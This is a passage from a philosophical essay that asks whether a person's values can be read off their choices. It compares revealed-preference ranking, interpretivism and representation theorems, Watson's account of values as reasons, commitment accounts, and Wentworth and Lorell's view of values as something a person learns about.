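- **The alternatives.** If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different options, Joe is not inconsistent at all. Infante and colleagues make the same point, which they take from the economist Michael Bacharach.
- **What the preferences are about.** If Joe cares about his diet over the whole week, cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday may be exactly what he wants.
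- **The rule.** If Joe takes the first acceptable thing he sees, his choice of cake shows that cake is good enough for him, but not that he prefers it to fruit.

Joe's behaviour at the counter fits all of these readings. To pick one, an analyst has to assume something about what matters to Joe, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer needs assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Some of these assumptions are much more intrusive than others. Most customers would accept that a cake's position makes no difference to its worth, but assuming that Joe ought to eat fruit is much more intrusive. Fumagalli accepts that anyone who reconstructs preferences needs evaluative assumptions, and attributes this to welfare being a partly evaluative concept. Kolmar's argument is a bigger problem for economists who claim to make no such assumptions. If it is right, they cannot present their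 rankings as mere reports of what people want, and they have to defend the assumptions they used.

Infante and colleagues suggest a modest way to proceed, which they call regularisation. They discuss a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. Her answers do not fit expected utility theory. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model in which people can give losses extra weight and treat equal differences in probability as unequal. The physician then removes these two effects and decides using the remaining utilities.

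A weakness of this method of finding the patient's true preferences is that the model describes how she chose without identifying an error in her reasoning. The change from a 99 to a 100 per cent chance may count for more in her choices than the change from 10 to 11 per cent, but this does not mean that she misjudged any of the probabilities. The survey stated them, and she could surely have repeated them correctly if asked.

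The physician still has to decide, and this theory requires a consistent set of utilities. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with using adjusted utilities as a simplified version of what the patient said. They compare this to a study of unemployment in which every job seeker must have one home address. Some people have two, so the researchers pick one, but nobody supposes this shows where the person truly lives. Ruth's sister can likewise adjust Ruth's answers to fill in the form, but if Ruth comes home and disagrees with the result, her sister has no grounds to say it was what Ruth wanted all along.

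## Are values anything more than a summary of preferences?

When Ruth comes home, she may read the form and say that taking the post goes against her values. Whether her sister could reasonably disagree depends on what values are. Ruth's values might be only the best description of how she chooses, or they might be her reasons for choosing, her lasting commitments, or something about herself that she is still finding out.

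### Values as the best description of a person

The philosopher David Lewis used the term "radical interpretation" for the task of working out what a person believes and wants without assuming anything about their mind. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) considers this task for Karl, an ordinary man. We may know every physical fact about Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances. Interpretivists hold that Karl's beliefs and desires, and therefore his values, are whatever the best interpretation of such facts assigns to him.

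The main argument for the view that values are only a summary of preferences is that it is hard to see what else could make it true that someone values something. If two people would act and speak alike in every possible situation, it is unclear what it would mean to say that only one of them cared about her children.

Interpreting an agent's preferences also requires assuming a good deal of consistency. Donald Davidson compared preference with length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what our numbers for length meant, so we interpret the phrase as transitive. Davidson thought we should interpret "prefers" the same way.

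Representation theorems seem to turn this idea into mathematics. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the typical form. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, then there are a probability function p and a utility function u for which

A ≻ B exactly when Σ p(s) · u(A, s) > Σ p(s) · u(B, s).

Each sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and u(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. Only one p fits, and only one u once we choose its zero and unit. So it seems we can work out both what she believes and how much she wants each outcome from her preferences alone.

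On a modest, constructivist reading of this result, the numbers only represent preferences, as economists since Pareto have said of utility. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* calls this the standard approach in decision theory. On this reading, a post's higher utility cannot explain why Ruth favours it.

Interpretivists who rely on the theorems also want u to describe what the person really wants. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no theorem shows this. Representing someone's preferences with u doesn't make u a description of what they really want, just as representing a cash machine as a bank clerk doesn't make it one.

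The other example is Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences (here meaning his dispositions to choose) fit an expected utility function perfectly. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he still acts in the way that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

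Such a case seems possible, since people's choices in everyday life can differ greatly from their desires. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. People also give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. The objection that desires and choices cannot differ this much is an extra assumption about psychology, and these examples count against it.

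Even the claim that only one p and one u fit depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if it stays dry. The theorem then gives rain a probability of one half. But she may think rain is only 25 per cent likely and value the money three times as much when it rains, because she takes taxis. Her preferences would be the same, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

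A function can therefore fit an agent's choices without anything like it producing them. Nor does the fit oblige her to keep choosing in line with the function. If a function fits all of Ruth's choices up to today and she chooses against it tomorrow, it will no longer fit, but she need not have made a mistake. Some philosophers have used the theorems to argue that people ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this argument also needs the assumption that p and u describe what the person actually believes and wants.

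Lewis's own version of interpretivism can account for Holmes. As Elliott explains it, a brain state counts as a desire because of what it does in typical people, even if it behaves differently in this person. Holmes can then have Moriarty's desires without acting on them. Lewis also held that a person's choices and sensory evidence always fit many different sets of beliefs and desires, so he ruled some of these sets out as ineligible. This theory is more plausible, but it means a person's values are no longer a summary of that person's choices, because those values depend on other people's brains and on limits to what anyone could want.

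### Values as reasons

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some good in what he desires, but his desire is stronger than his opinion of its object would justify. "What he most wants" can therefore mean what he desires most strongly or what he values most.

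Knowing what a person desires does not tell us whether they value it. Watson compares two men who both forgo sex. One thinks sex has some value but expects celibacy to give him a more fulfilling life, so he accepts a loss. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so in his own view he loses nothing. Both men rank celibacy above a life with sex, but they have different values.

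Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Health, beauty and humour are "thick" concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. We can't tell how a preference extends to new options without knowing which concepts it is based on.

For example, suppose three pharmacists all turn down a department post that would leave them two free evenings a week, and keep jobs that leave them five. All three score the department post at 9 for what it does for patients and their present job at 5. The table gives their answers if the hospital then offers more free evenings:

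| How the pharmacist decides | 2 evenings | 3 evenings | 4 evenings | 5 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.6 × evenings to 0.4 × patient score | declines | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Insists on four evenings, then goes by patients | declines | declines | accepts | accepts |
| Goes by evenings, and by patients only in a tie | declines | declines | declines | accepts |

Their first answers give all three the same ranking, so nobody could use it to predict who would accept the next offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages, which would keep the information the ranking leaves out. The person evaluates the options by each concept separately, then "commensurates" the results (weighs them against each other) as far as she can, and then decides.

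A defender of utility functions could answer that a function of evenings and patient scores would also predict the later answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this is an improvement but see two problems. First, many evaluative concepts are not simple, directly observable features of an option. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer. Second, a utility function assumes that a person can always weigh her values against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better and also that they are not equally good.

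Slightly improving one option can distinguish such a gap in preferences from indifference. If A and B are equal and A+ is slightly better than A, then A+ must be better than B. Suppose Ruth cannot choose between the department post and the part-time one. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for either post would make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose after the raise, assigning a single number to each post misrepresents her preferences.

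The hardest problem for this view is finding out which reasons a person really acts on. In the kidney study, the people with the steadiest answers said they used more features than their choices showed. Someone may also judge that her career matters most because her parents always told her so, yet feel nothing when it goes well. It would be odd to say without qualification that she values it. *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press, also mentions the worry that the account is too demanding for children and people with Alzheimer's disease. They can clearly care about things, even if they have trouble judging what is good.

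### Values as commitments

Another approach looks for values in what a person sticks to. Michael Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) describes adults as agents who reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as carrying projects through over time. On Bratman's view, someone endorses a desire when she treats it as a reason, has a policy of doing so, and has no conflicting policy. Ruth might have a policy of taking her children's evenings into account whenever she considers a job. Such a policy is meant to hold from week to week, whereas Frankfurt's second-order desires can change with her mood.

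DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* applies a similar idea to Joe in the cafeteria. DesRoches takes the notion of a value commitment from Valerie Tiberius, who thinks a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil their values. Joe's commitment to health is normative because he takes it to give him reasons, affective because he feels good about being healthy, and stable because it lasts from one situation to the next and he would still approve of it on reflection. When Joe follows a plan based on this commitment, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences.

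This explains how a value can have authority over a stronger desire. Suppose that, by Joe's standards as he walks in, a healthy lunch is worth 10 and the cake is worth 4. He knows he will be tempted at the counter. He could drink a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving, but the discomfort would be worth −2.

| Strategy | What Joe does | Value to Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | plans to eat fruit, then takes the cake | 4 |
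| Sophisticated | drinks the water, then takes the fruit | 8 |
| Resolute | sticks to his plan and takes the fruit | 10 |

DesRoches concludes that Joe should be resolute if he can. If we fitted a ranking to Joe's choices at the counter, his plan would be either irrelevant or one more preference that was outweighed.

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) suggests how an interviewer could tell values from other policies. A driver has a policy of watching the road, but only to avoid a crash, and would happily leave it to a machine. Someone who is honest with her friends may think that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. She would not want a clone to do it for her, even if she got the same benefits. Edelman would count only policies of the second kind as values.

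Edelman would also ask which options a person had looked for. For example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she considered many ways of taking responsibility, her choice expresses that value. If she was desperate for any job that would feed her children, her choice mostly shows her difficult circumstances, and Edelman would leave it out of a record of her values.

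Commitments are often too general to settle a particular choice. Joe can be committed to his health and still eat cake on Fridays, and somebody has to decide whether today is an exception. As the critics of purified preferences pointed out, that decision may depend on where the cake is. DesRoches accepts that values-based preferences do not apply to every choice. Ruth is probably committed both to her children and to her patients, so her sister could not tell from those commitments alone which box to tick.

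It is also unclear why an old commitment, such as Ruth's commitment at 28 to her work, should bind a person who no longer sees the point of it. DesRoches avoids this difficulty by requiring that the person still approve of the commitment on reflection. But then much of its authority seems to come from her present judgement, as in Watson's account, and the commitment mainly helps her act on that judgement when she is tempted not to.

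### Values as something to learn about

Ruth might commit to running the department and discover within a month that she hates giving orders. She would naturally say she had been wrong about what she wanted. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take this way of speaking seriously in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They propose that the brain treats its own reward signals, such as enjoyment or disgust, as evidence about the person's values, much as it treats what the eyes see as evidence about objects.

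Wentworth and Lorell ask what a person's reward signals are evidence about. They imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can still study it, predict what it will look like next, and be wrong about it, because a single object explains the many images more briefly than a list of them would. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact account of many of her reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people's signals might not fit together like this, in which case those who doubt that such values exist would be right.

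On this account, values are a summary of rewards rather than choices. A ranking of Ruth's preferences is therefore an estimate of her values and can be wrong.

The account also offers a way to tell a change of values from a change of mind about them. Someone may think she values power and then find that she can't bear to step on others to get it. If she would have felt this way all along, she has learned something about values she already had. But if her body starts to produce different signals, as it may in pregnancy or old age, her values have changed. We can write the test in terms of L, the length of the shortest description of something. If R is the record of rewards, the person's values changed from V₁ to V₂ when

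L(V₁) + L(V₂) + L(date of change) + L(R given V₁ and V₂) < L(V) + L(R given V),

where V is the best single valuation for the whole period. Suppose a single valuation of Ruth's signals takes 100 units to write down and leaves 400 units of exceptions over thirteen years. Two valuations take 200 units, the date takes 10, and the exceptions take 250. The description with two valuations is shorter (460 against 500), so her values changed. With a quarter as many signals, the exceptions would shrink to 100 and about 63, and the single valuation would be shorter (200 against 273). A short record therefore tends to make values look constant.

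One objection is that people's values often change. Suppose a woman thought at sixteen that fame was the highest aim in life and is now embarrassed by the idea. She may never have really valued fame, or her values may have changed as she grew up. The test could distinguish between these explanations if somebody had recorded how she felt at sixteen, but she has only her memories. The cold-water experiment showed that people's memories of an experience can differ a lot from what they felt at the time.

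Someone also has to decide which signals to trust. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television screen that suddenly turns half blue. Viewers blame the television and do not conclude that the object on screen has changed. But a reader objected that some people who take drugs find the experience wonderful and see nothing wrong with pursuing it. The signals may be the same for a person who considers the rush an error and a person who values it, so the difference seems to lie in their attitudes to it. That brings back the question of which attitudes have authority.

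When a person faces a new situation, she may also not yet have a view for anyone to learn, because nobody is born with an idea of everything she will encounter. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a powerful state because it prevents worse violence. If either could happen, the child did not already hold one of these views.

We could explain any change in values, including the child's, by assuming that the person always valued something more basic, such as safety or pleasure. But knowing that a man seeks pleasure does not help us predict whether he will take to jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately work towards a value that they cannot yet fully appreciate, such as a love of fine cooking. These cases don't rule out genuine discoveries, like the one about power, but they suggest that values are open-ended. Even a perfect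 summary of Ruth's values today would then leave out some of what she will come to care about.

### A smoker and a woman without memories

A man may smoke every day and always wish that he did not. A function fitted to his choices of whether to smoke ranks smoking above not smoking. An interpretivist can use more evidence, such as the fact that he throws away his cigarettes on Sundays and would take a pill to end the craving. On Lewis's version of interpretivism, his wish can be a real desire to stop if it is a state that leads most people to stop, even though it rarely has that effect on him.

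Watson would ask whether the man enjoys smoking or only wants to relieve his craving. If he only wants relief, his reason to smoke is also a reason to get rid of the craving, and the pill would serve just as well. If he also enjoys smoking, he values it to some extent, though less than he desires it. Either way, if he values stopping more than smoking, his desire to smoke prevents him from getting what he most values, and Watson calls his smoking unfree.

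The commitment accounts require more than a wish to stop smoking. If a smoker has never made a plan to stop and gives his health no weight when he buys cigarettes, his wish is not a commitment, however often he has it. Watson could still say that the smoker values stopping. Wentworth and Lorell could dismiss the pleasure of nicotine as a distorted signal of his values, but if weeks without cigarettes brought him no pride or relief either, then on their account he may care less about stopping than he thinks.

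A woman who has lost all memory of her past choices might still choose as she did before. If values are the best description of how someone chooses, she has kept hers. Watson would want to know whether she still thinks her choices are good. If she turns down evening work and can say what is good about evenings with her children, her values have survived, but if she sees no point in her choice, it is only a habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a habit can store the result of earlier evaluations, so others could still explain the habit by what she used to value.

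A mother who does not remember making a plan cannot be resolute about it, but she may still treat her children as a reason for her choices. Edelman's interview might miss this, because the interviewer asks about recent occasions and the options she considered then.

For Wentworth and Lorell, whether the woman's values are the same depends on whether her reward signals are the same. In a discussion of their essay, a reader imagined the reverse case, in which a person loses all reward signals and can program new ones. Wentworth and Lorell answered that much everyday planning relies on stored estimates of value, which would last for a while and could guide the repair. They compared this to restoring a lost database from a temporary copy. The woman may likewise be relying on stored estimates that she cannot consciously recall. If her injury had permanently changed her reward signals but left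 her habits intact, her values would have changed without any change in her choices. An interpretivist who relied only on her choices would have to say that her values had not changed.

The accounts therefore call for different evidence against a ranking:

| Account of values | What would show that a ranking is wrong about them |
|---|---|
| Best description | another description explains more of what the person does and would do |
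| Reasons | she sees less good in the top option than in one below it |
| Commitments | she keeps making plans against the top option and regards each lapse as a failure |
| Learning | getting the top option is less rewarding than expected, and nothing has distorted the signals |

These kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions. Suppose Ruth takes the department post and finds it less rewarding than she expected. After six months, she stays because she still thinks the patients need a competent head. For Watson and DesRoches, her staying for this reason is good evidence that the post fits her values. For Wentworth and Lorell, her disappointment over those six months is evidence that she values the post less than she thought, unless leaving would make her feel even worse. Her sister might then advise her to resign, and Ruth could reasonably answer that she had never expected to enjoy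 the post.
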